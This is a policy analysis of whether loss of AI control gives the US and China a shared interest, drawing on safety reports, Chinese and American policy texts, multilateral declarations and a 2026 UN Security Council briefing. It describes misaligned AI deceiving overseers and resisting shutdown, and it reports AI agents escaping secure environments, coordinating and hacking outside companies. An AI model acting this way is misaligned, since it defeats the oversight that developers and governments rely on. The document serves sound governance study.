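# Loss of Control as the Shared Interest in US–China AI Dialogue

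## What loss of control means and why rivals might share an interest in preventing it

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and each treats the other as its chief competitor. Their governments have also begun to discuss the technology's dangers, including the possibility that people lose control of it. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports President Trump's view that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China.

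Rivalry and dialogue also coexisted in the spring. Before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). After the visit, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the leaders had put AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, while competition in advanced technology kept intensifying.

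Rival states can still cooperate to prevent something that would hurt them both. One argument for US–China talks on AI is that loss of control would hurt both countries. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what "loss of control" covers, since some AI dangers threaten everyone and others threaten only the side that falls behind.

### Loss of control and misalignment

A useful definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), used the phrase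 "no clear path to regaining control" instead, and defined control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. The 2026 wording also covers cases where a clear path exists but taking it would be ruinous, such as when a government could stop a rogue system only by switching off its own power grid.

For the 2025 edition, the United States nominated an adviser from its Department of Commerce, and China nominated one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The 2026 panel's list of countries includes China but not the United States. Neither government has committed itself to anything by taking part.

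Loss of control has an active and a passive form. In the active form, an AI system undermines oversight, for instance by concealing what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, opaque or complex to check, or trust them so much that they stop checking. Bengio linked the passive form to automation bias, the well-documented habit of going along with whatever a machine recommends, and added that a government may delegate more than it otherwise would to stay ahead of a competitor. The 2026 edition concentrates on the active form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a scientists' research agenda, covers both in its definition.

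Some researchers would widen the term further. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that severe enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI system that knocked out a country's communications and payments might leave its government unable to govern.

Most explanations of why an AI system might undermine the people who run it involve misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its aims line by line, so the result may differ from what they had in mind. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.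 A system can also learn the wrong aim from a sound reward. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A misaligned system with far greater abilities might have reason to deceive its overseers or resist being switched off, because either would help it keep pursuing its aim.

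Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must be inclined to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Misalignment alone would therefore not be enough. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Some regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

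In February 2026 the same writers judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to permit loss of control. Incidents that summer made those signs harder to dismiss, because they happened outside the laboratory demonstrations that had provided most of the earlier evidence. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together before attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies continued to run and study their models afterwards, so the incidents fall well short of the definition of loss of control.

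### Dangers that remain when AI obeys

Much of what governments fear from AI is misuse, in which people direct an AI system to cause harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. Misuse does not involve loss of control, because the system does what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues therefore separate "malicious use" from "malfunctions", the category that includes loss of control.

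An obedient system can also do great damage by accident. Suppose a commander orders an AI-guided battery to fire on incoming missiles, but the radar has mistaken an airliner for one. The battery fires as ordered, and the commander, who could have halted it at any moment, sees no reason to. A more obedient system would not have helped, because the commander believed the airliner was a missile.

States are also rivals over controllable AI, which obeys its operator and can therefore be used by one state against another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews some of the fears, including that an advanced AI might cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by designing an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, doubts this and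 expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. Even so, fear of a disarming first strike might alone make a state quicker to shoot in a crisis. Better control of an American system would give Beijing more reason to worry about Washington's intentions, because the system would carry them out more reliably.

One way to separate these dangers is to imagine solved alignment, a condition in which every advanced AI reliably does what its operator intends, whoever the operator is. A terrorist's AI would still help the terrorist, and a commander could still give a mistaken order, because the condition guarantees only obedience. Rendall and colleagues expect states and their leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, and they think this could end in catastrophe even with well-aligned systems.

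### Why an uncontrolled AI would threaten both sides

The argument for a shared interest is that an AI system outside anyone's control could harm the country that built it. The government whose companies built the system could not order it to spare the home country's power stations or army. Those might well be the first things within its reach, since it would start out in that country's data centres. So a government that cared only about its own survival would still have reason to keep its own AI under control, whatever its rival did.

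Each government could do this much alone, through laws governing its own companies. Diplomacy becomes useful because the damage would probably cross borders. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do. It might also offer its source code to foreign governments, with instructions, in exchange for their help. Each government therefore has a stake in whether the other country's laboratories keep control of their models. If one side warns the other of a dangerous failure, or shares a good method for detecting deception in AI systems, it also protects itself.

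The race for the lead works differently. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one party can win it, and they quote Trump's summary from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Many people think of the prize as a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. In such a contest, whatever helps one side hurts the other, so each has reason to hide what it knows. But a state that reached superintelligence first and lost control of it would have won nothing, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that the AI might then take the dominant position the state had hoped for.

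Solving alignment would remove most of the fear of an escaped AI, and with it most of the reason to help a rival prevent one. The incentive to build powerful AI first would remain, and would arguably grow, because a government could race without the risk of being destroyed by its own invention.

The word "most" is needed because solving alignment would not prevent every kind of loss of control. Bengio noted that a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. A perfectly obedient AI would carry out that instruction. Passive loss of control could also still happen, since people can rely too heavily on systems that do exactly what they ask. The rivals would also still share other interests that don't depend on misalignment, such as keeping biological weapons from terrorists and avoiding a war neither wants.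 Those interests might support agreements too.

Even if alignment remains unsolved, the argument is weaker for less serious failures. If an escaped system wrecked only one company's data centres, the rival government might be quietly pleased. The argument also depends on leaders believing that the danger is real, and Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news story on the September summit, Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said that the technology must develop under human control.

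The hardest problem is that a government can believe loss of control is a real danger and still risk it. Bengio warned that competition can lead countries to accept larger risks to stay ahead. If avoiding loss of control takes a lot of slow safety work, intense competition also makes it less likely that anyone will do enough of it. A common interest in avoiding a disaster gives each side a motive for restraint, but no assurance that the other will be restrained.

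### How the two countries talk, and how to read the results

American and Chinese exchanges on AI take place at two levels. Official dialogue, or Track 1, is between governments, which can use it to make binding commitments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, scientists or former officials, who can speak more freely about technical matters and their own governments' mistakes, but nobody has to follow their recommendations. A scientists' statement that AI must remain under human control is therefore good evidence of what experts in both countries believe, but much weaker evidence of what either government would give up.

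Outsiders seldom see transcripts of official talks. They see readouts, the summaries each government publishes, which may not agree. After the September 2026 summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, as Berkowitz reported, said that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for the technology. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China, in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and did not use the new term. The two governments' statements, which appear side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

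That small mismatch may mean nothing. The vagueness of both texts is a bigger obstacle. Both refer to "risks and benefits" and to "incidents" without specifying which risks or what would count as an incident. Other readouts are even less specific. A few days before the summit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried a report from the state news agency Xinhua that described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a stock diplomatic phrase that could describe talks on almost any subject.

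Three questions help show whether a US–China meeting on AI reflected a shared fear of losing control, and whether it produced cooperation or only friendly words. The first is which danger the parties named: loss of control, misuse, an accident with an obedient system, the other side's use of controllable AI, or just "risks". The second is what each side committed to do beyond talking again. The third is whether its reason for that commitment would remain if alignment were solved. A pact to share methods for keeping AI obedient would lose most of its point once every AI obeyed, while a promise not to use obedient AI against the other side's nuclear forces would matter as much as before.

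## What American and Chinese policy documents say about losing control of AI

What a government tells its own companies and officials about AI escaping human control can help show whether it meant what it signed in a joint statement or only wanted to avoid an argument with the other signatories. In early 2024, American documents discussed this danger much more than Chinese ones did. By September 2026, China's main AI standards body had made preventing loss of control a formal principle, while the American official leading talks with Beijing had said the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead.

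### A comparison of 44 documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, gathered in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. They included government policies, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience.

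They marked every passage that dealt with a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI policy documents. This gave them 430 quotations, 241 of them Chinese. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed in each category and discussed their differences until they agreed on a grade. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases.

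| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Poor performance in unusual conditions; bias and discrimination; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; model evaluations; adversarial testing (trying to make a system misbehave) |
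| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

Siddiqui and colleagues did not grade loss of control separately. They included it under "dangerous capabilities", together with help in building weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion, so the moderate grade for that category averages some very different results. The two countries agreed quite closely about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the researchers found little recognition in China of the danger of mass persuasion. They found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade human oversight, but said that Americans discussed these abilities much more widely. The moderate grade is weak evidence that both governments feared losing control of AI, because it largely reflects a shared fear of weapons,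 which is a fear of misuse.

Even on weapons, the two countries approached the problem differently. A Chinese state think tank tested whether models gave out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much an AI system would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find online.

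The study has serious limits as a guide to government opinion. The researchers did not formally measure inter-coder reliability, which is how often people working separately classify the same passage in the same way. They had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and 16 of the 44 came from companies. The American government material also leaned heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that the topics two countries agree on are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

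### What prominent people said

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public remarks from the same period by officials, leading academics and company experts in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate committee that a sufficiently powerful AI without safeguards might threaten all of humanity. US Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

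These quotations show that influential people in both countries took the danger seriously, but not how many did, because Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. They described the Chinese scholars who worried about human extinction as an influential minority. American politicians who worried about catastrophe did not always mean loss of control. Four senators, led by Mitt Romney, proposed a framework for "extreme AI risks" in 2024, but the passage Wasil and Durgin quote from it is about terrorists and foreign adversaries using AI to develop weapons.

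### China's safety frameworks

The clearest official Chinese texts on loss of control come from TC260, a committee that writes many of the country's technical standards for AI. It works under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has replaced it each September since.

The second version, in 2025, added a principle of ensuring trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. According to Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out sudden leaps in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humanity for control. TC260 recommended that people keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control"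 for extreme situations.

This is recognisably the danger that worries Western researchers, apart from the self-awareness. Most Western accounts of misalignment do not require an AI to be conscious, so a regulator who waited for signs of consciousness might miss the danger.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on September 14, 2026, has a more urgent tone. In its preface, the committee wrote that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency as models learn to improve themselves. It called for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. It kept the principle on loss of control and added an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It also called innovation and development the "first task" (第一要务) of AI policy, and risk prevention the policy's starting point and goal.

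Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the 2025 framework is guidance rather than regulation. It covers nearly thirty risks without making clear which the Communist Party considers most important. But its contributors included the country's most influential technical organisations close to government and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, so it is reasonable evidence of what China's AI policy experts thought.

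Sheehan and Singer also asked whether TC260 was writing mainly for foreigners, and concluded that its audience was primarily domestic. TC260 did publish an official English translation, and it presented the first version as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in 2023. But it released the second version during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly the week after. More importantly, the first version led to standards: within four months TC260 had drafted a list of those needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of the ones on labelling AI-generated content were in force. A domestic audience makes the passages on loss of control harder to dismiss as diplomacy, but it doesn't show that regulators will give loss of control the same priority as labelling.

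### What "controllable" means in Chinese

Chinese officials often say that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CNR on China's latest AI safety governance framework, ends with experts using the phrase. According to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk by the state think tank CAICT, Xi's 2023 initiative called for improving the same three qualities, plus fairness. Chinese authorities use "controllable" more broadly than an American reader might expect. It sometimes means that people can correct an AI system or switch it off, but an American reader could easily assume that it always does.

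The Chinese term for "loss of control" (失控) is also loose. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. The paper proposes that control is lost when either the system fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A delivery robot that went to the wrong address would meet the first condition, even if anyone could pick it up. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* would exclude this case because regaining control is easy.

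The glossary also lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a category taken from TC260's 2025 framework. It refers to the risk that terrorists will misuse AI to learn how to make these weapons. Chinese and American negotiators might therefore agree to work on "loss of control" without realizing at first that one side means terrorism.

Two senses of control matter most here. The first is technical control by people over a machine. TC260 used this sense in its 2025 framework when it wrote of preventing risks to humanity's survival and keeping AI "always under human control". The second is political control by the state over what AI produces and who may use it. In the same framework, TC260 called for filters to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". In its statement on the framework, the Cyberspace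 Administration referred to a "controllable AI development ecosystem", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An ecosystem is not a single machine, so this presumably means control by the regulator.

An AI system can be out of control in one sense but not the other. If a user in Shanghai asks a chatbot for a leaflet calling for the end of one-party rule and the chatbot writes it, the chatbot has obeyed its user, but the Cyberspace Administration would regard the result as a serious failure of control. A model that deceived its developers about its aims could still pass every content test if it never wrote a forbidden sentence.

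In security requirements from 2024 that Wasil and Durgin quote, TC260 addressed both kinds of control. It told companies to be cautious about models that could deceive people or copy and modify themselves, and to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival centre of power, so it has good reason to fear AI that nobody controls. Sheehan and Singer make this connection when they describe the worry that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Chinese talk of human control is not merely a euphemism for censorship, and the party's political motive may make its fear of losing control of AI more sincere.

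Still, the United States can share only the technical aim, because it has no interest in helping Beijing suppress leaflets. Solving alignment would not achieve the political aim and might make it harder to achieve, because an AI that reliably obeyed its users would obey dissidents too.

### How Washington ranks the risks

Official American language changed sharply after Trump returned to office. Siddiqui and colleagues noted that his administration avoided the word "safety", and quoted Vice President JD Vance as saying, "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety."

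The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race that the United States must win. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, largely because the armed forces and other agencies will struggle to rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. It asks the government to test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks and weapons. The plan therefore treats control mainly as a way to make AI more useful and prevent misuse. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that both countries want to avoid catastrophe from "runaway AI", and complains that neither country's plan mentions the other, though the American plan does call for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

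Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter, telling the Economic Club of New York on June 23, 2026, that the "biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". He described himself as one of the "point people" on AI policy and the point person on economic relations with China. Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that he considered this risk greater than the risks to safety or jobs.

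The line does not appear in Bessent's prepared speech, *Remarks from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, which mentions AI only in a list of industries that make a nation powerful. The remark was apparently unscripted and shouldn't be read as a formal ranking of threats. But he made a similar point in September, saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee spoke in similar terms two days after the June remark, calling America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to a news story republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026).

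At the same June event, Bessent spoke of balancing safety against innovation so that the United States could keep its lead, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. As that headline suggests, he had been worrying about attacks on the payment system. In May, The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that his department was also helping the 11 largest banks fix weaknesses in their software. These are sensible precautions against hackers who use AI, but they are little evidence either way about whether he fears that people could lose control of AI itself.

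By November, Bessent was putting more weight on common dangers. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, he presented the dialogue agreed in September as a way to address shared risks. The two governments would use it to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also stressed human judgment, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), but made no commitment to slow development. He added that "We should harbour no illusions" about the two countries' differences, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026).

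In May Bessent said he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead in AI, and in June he said China was willing to talk because the United States led. If the main reason for talking were a danger to both countries, it ought to hold whichever of them was ahead. An American government that had fallen behind would arguably have more reason to ask how Chinese laboratories kept their models under control. Bessent may have emphasised American strength simply to defend the talks to an audience that distrusted them.

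### Judging concern by conduct

Official statements are easy to make, and officials tailor them to particular audiences. In the week that TC260 published its third framework, China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering" and resisted American companies' calls to slow AI development. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that the Trump administration had also rejected those calls, citing the race with China.

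A government can fear losing control of AI and still refuse to slow down, because competition can push it to take a risk it believes is real. Beijing also had reason to be suspicious of the request to slow down, because the companies making it were mostly ahead of China's. The measures a government imposes on its own industry are better evidence of whether it is afraid, especially if they are expensive and no other motive explains them well.

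China's existing rules are stricter than America's in some ways, but most of them could be explained by concerns other than losing control of AI. Graylin notes that the Chinese government reviews AI models before companies release them. A government afraid of losing control might well do this, but so would one that wanted to censor chatbots, and Sheehan and Singer judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive behind China's binding AI rules. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a national safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described it as addressing data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Testing whether models deceive their examiners or resist being switched off would be much better evidence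 of concern about loss of control.

Some of the more basic testing isn't in place yet either. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a Cyberspace Administration technical centre that helped to write the framework, told CNR that China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards.

The strongest evidence that either government takes loss of control seriously would be a decision to stop one of its own leading companies from releasing a valuable model because it had failed a test for loss of control. A binding requirement to run such tests would be weaker evidence. China has already proposed a testing requirement in its 2025 framework, which, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, would have developers test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. TC260 took about a year to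 get from its first framework to working standards on labelling. If the tests for loss of control take much longer, the reason may be that they are technically harder, since researchers everywhere are still working out how to measure such risks. Another possible reason is that labelling helps the state police what people read, while the tests would mainly hinder Chinese companies.

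## The Bletchley Declaration and later multilateral statements

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed a joint warning about control of AI at Bletchley Park on November 1, 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse of frontier AI or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

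That phrase describes misalignment more clearly than loss of control. The signatories did not define "issue of control", which could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or an AI that nobody can switch off. They later accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration therefore allows the more serious reading but did not require any government to adopt it.

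The signatories also agreed that bias, privacy, fairness, transparency, accountability and human rights needed attention, and noted that AI could generate deceptive content. Within frontier AI, they worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where the obvious danger is deliberate misuse.

The signatories promised little beyond study and more meetings, and no clause obliges a government to stop, delay or inspect anything. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. Each country would write its own policies. The signatories "encouraged" AI developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and agreed to meet again in 2024.

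### Wording that both governments could accept

Much of the declaration leaves each government to decide what it has agreed to. The signatories repeatedly qualified their promises with "where appropriate" or "as appropriate", and countries may classify risks according to their "national circumstances". The signatories also never specified whose intent counts as "human intent". An American official could take the phrase to mean the intentions of a model's developers, while a Chinese official could include the regulator's intentions and so keep the political sense of "controllable" alongside the technical one.

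The Bletchley Declaration also gives each side some language it likes. Its first paragraph mentions human rights and fundamental freedoms, and a later passage mentions help for developing countries, a favourite theme of Chinese diplomacy. The declaration omits military AI and export controls on advanced chips, on which Washington and Beijing probably could not have agreed on wording.

The more practical business took place the next day without China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from the main Western AI companies and recognised the importance of working together on testing. The same group issued the leaders' declaration at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024 (UK government, 2024). China may have been more willing to sign the Bletchley Declaration because its broad text gave China no role or duties in the narrower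 arrangements.

Solving alignment would remove most of the need for the declaration's language on control and for research on making models follow human intent. The concerns about biotechnology and cyberattacks would remain, since an obedient AI helps whoever is using it. The concern about bias would also remain, because a recruitment program that faithfully carries out a bigoted employer's instructions is still biased. The clause on testing would still be partly relevant. Governments would still want to know whether a model could help design a pathogen, but they would have less need to check whether it was deceiving its examiners, unless they suspected that its operator had told it to.

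### Who signed the later texts

Of the five later texts in the table below, the two governments both backed three, and none of those three names loss of control.

| Text | United States | China | Does it name loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Partly, as "issues of control" |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | No |
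| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Did not join | Yes, as AI that evades human oversight |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Declined | Signed | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has the plainest language. In it, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model might be able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. They mentioned preventing "misalignment" as well as misuse, and planned to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. If alignment were solved, a threshold for evading oversight would matter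 much less, but one for help with biological weapons would matter as much as before.

China did not join the most explicit multilateral statement on loss of control, so only one of the two leading AI powers backs it. Disagreement about the danger seems an unlikely reason, because TC260's own framework the next year described AI that copies itself and acquires outside resources. Beijing may have been reluctant to endorse thresholds that a mostly Western group would later define.

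The United States and China readily supported each other's UN resolutions on a different subject. The United States led the first, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on March 21, 2024. On July 1 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI, which the United States co-sponsored. In between, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI.

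Both resolutions deal only with non-military AI. The American one encourages human oversight, meaning that people can review automated decisions. Such review might help someone whose benefits claim a program had wrongly refused, but it has little to do with an AI that resists being switched off. Both resolutions would be almost as relevant if alignment were solved, because their main purpose is to spread the benefits of AI that works. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are also not binding, so each government could support the other's while giving up very little.

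In Paris the following February, 58 countries, including China, signed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), along with the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The statement has no language about losing control, so such language cannot explain the American refusal. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the one risk they specifically committed to keep addressing was the threat to "information integrity". They also reaffirmed their support for a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. At the summit, Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", which suggests that even this statement went further than the new administration wanted.

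The United States again backed a summit declaration a year later, in India. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, had endorsed it. The list in the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has since grown to 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "control", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. At Bletchley, governments had called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's potential risks, while in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of its "potential security aspects" remained important. The rest of the declaration is largely about access, skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, which would matter at least as much if there were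 no risk of losing control of AI.

Washington may have signed the New Delhi declaration because it omits the safety language, or because it omits the Paris statement's support for UN processes, to which the Trump administration has also objected. Either way, the number of countries endorsing a summit declaration rose from 28 to 90 while the phrase about control disappeared, so the number of signatories is poor evidence that governments share a fear of losing control of AI.

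### The Security Council in September 2026

The UN took up loss of control again after incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. On September 23, France convened a ministerial briefing of the Security Council on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including potential loss of human control.

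The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Borenstein (2026) reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. He said the people who warn that AI will kill everyone are the same people who warn about climate change. Less than an hour earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had warned of AI agents "going rogue" and called for a multilateral framework. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) adds that Trump promised to lead "safely and responsibly" and to have the Department of Justice watch AI closely. He therefore rejected international control more clearly than he rejected all oversight.

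At the Council, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for much of what the US president had just refused. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI could threaten humanity as a whole if people managed it badly, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Their requests carry some weight because their companies would have to follow any rules. But those companies also lead the market, and common standards can favor established companies over newcomers.

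In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio appealed directly to shared interest, saying that the Council faced a threat none of its members would choose. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes him as saying that none of them could contain it alone. Altman made a similar appeal, recalling that countries that compete "and don't always like each other very much" had come together before over a powerful new technology.

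Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes speakers' proposals that depend to very different degrees on alignment being unsolved. Amodei wanted common tests for loss of control, which would find little if every AI obeyed. He also wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to check one another's capabilities and promises. Those would remain useful even if alignment were solved, and checking a rival's capabilities might become more important once the rival could rely on its systems in a war. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and keep them safe. If alignment were solved, companies could easily show that they met the first of these conditions.

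Bengio named concentration of power as a separate threat, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few countries and the rest. An obedient AI does not correct this asymmetry and could easily make it worse, because the strongest country could then use its lead with confidence.

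Nearly all the speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared mechanism, Altman for fast reporting and secure channels, and Amodei for notice of incidents that matter to global security. If alignment were solved, governments would no longer need warnings that a laboratory's own agents had escaped, but they would still want to hear about a cyberattack by criminals using AI.

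The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. This was a considerable change from December 2024, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken presided over a Council meeting on AI and the British diplomat Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership in governing the technology (*AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Yet within days of Trump's speech, his administration had agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Washington evidently objected less to reporting incidents than to reporting them through a global body.

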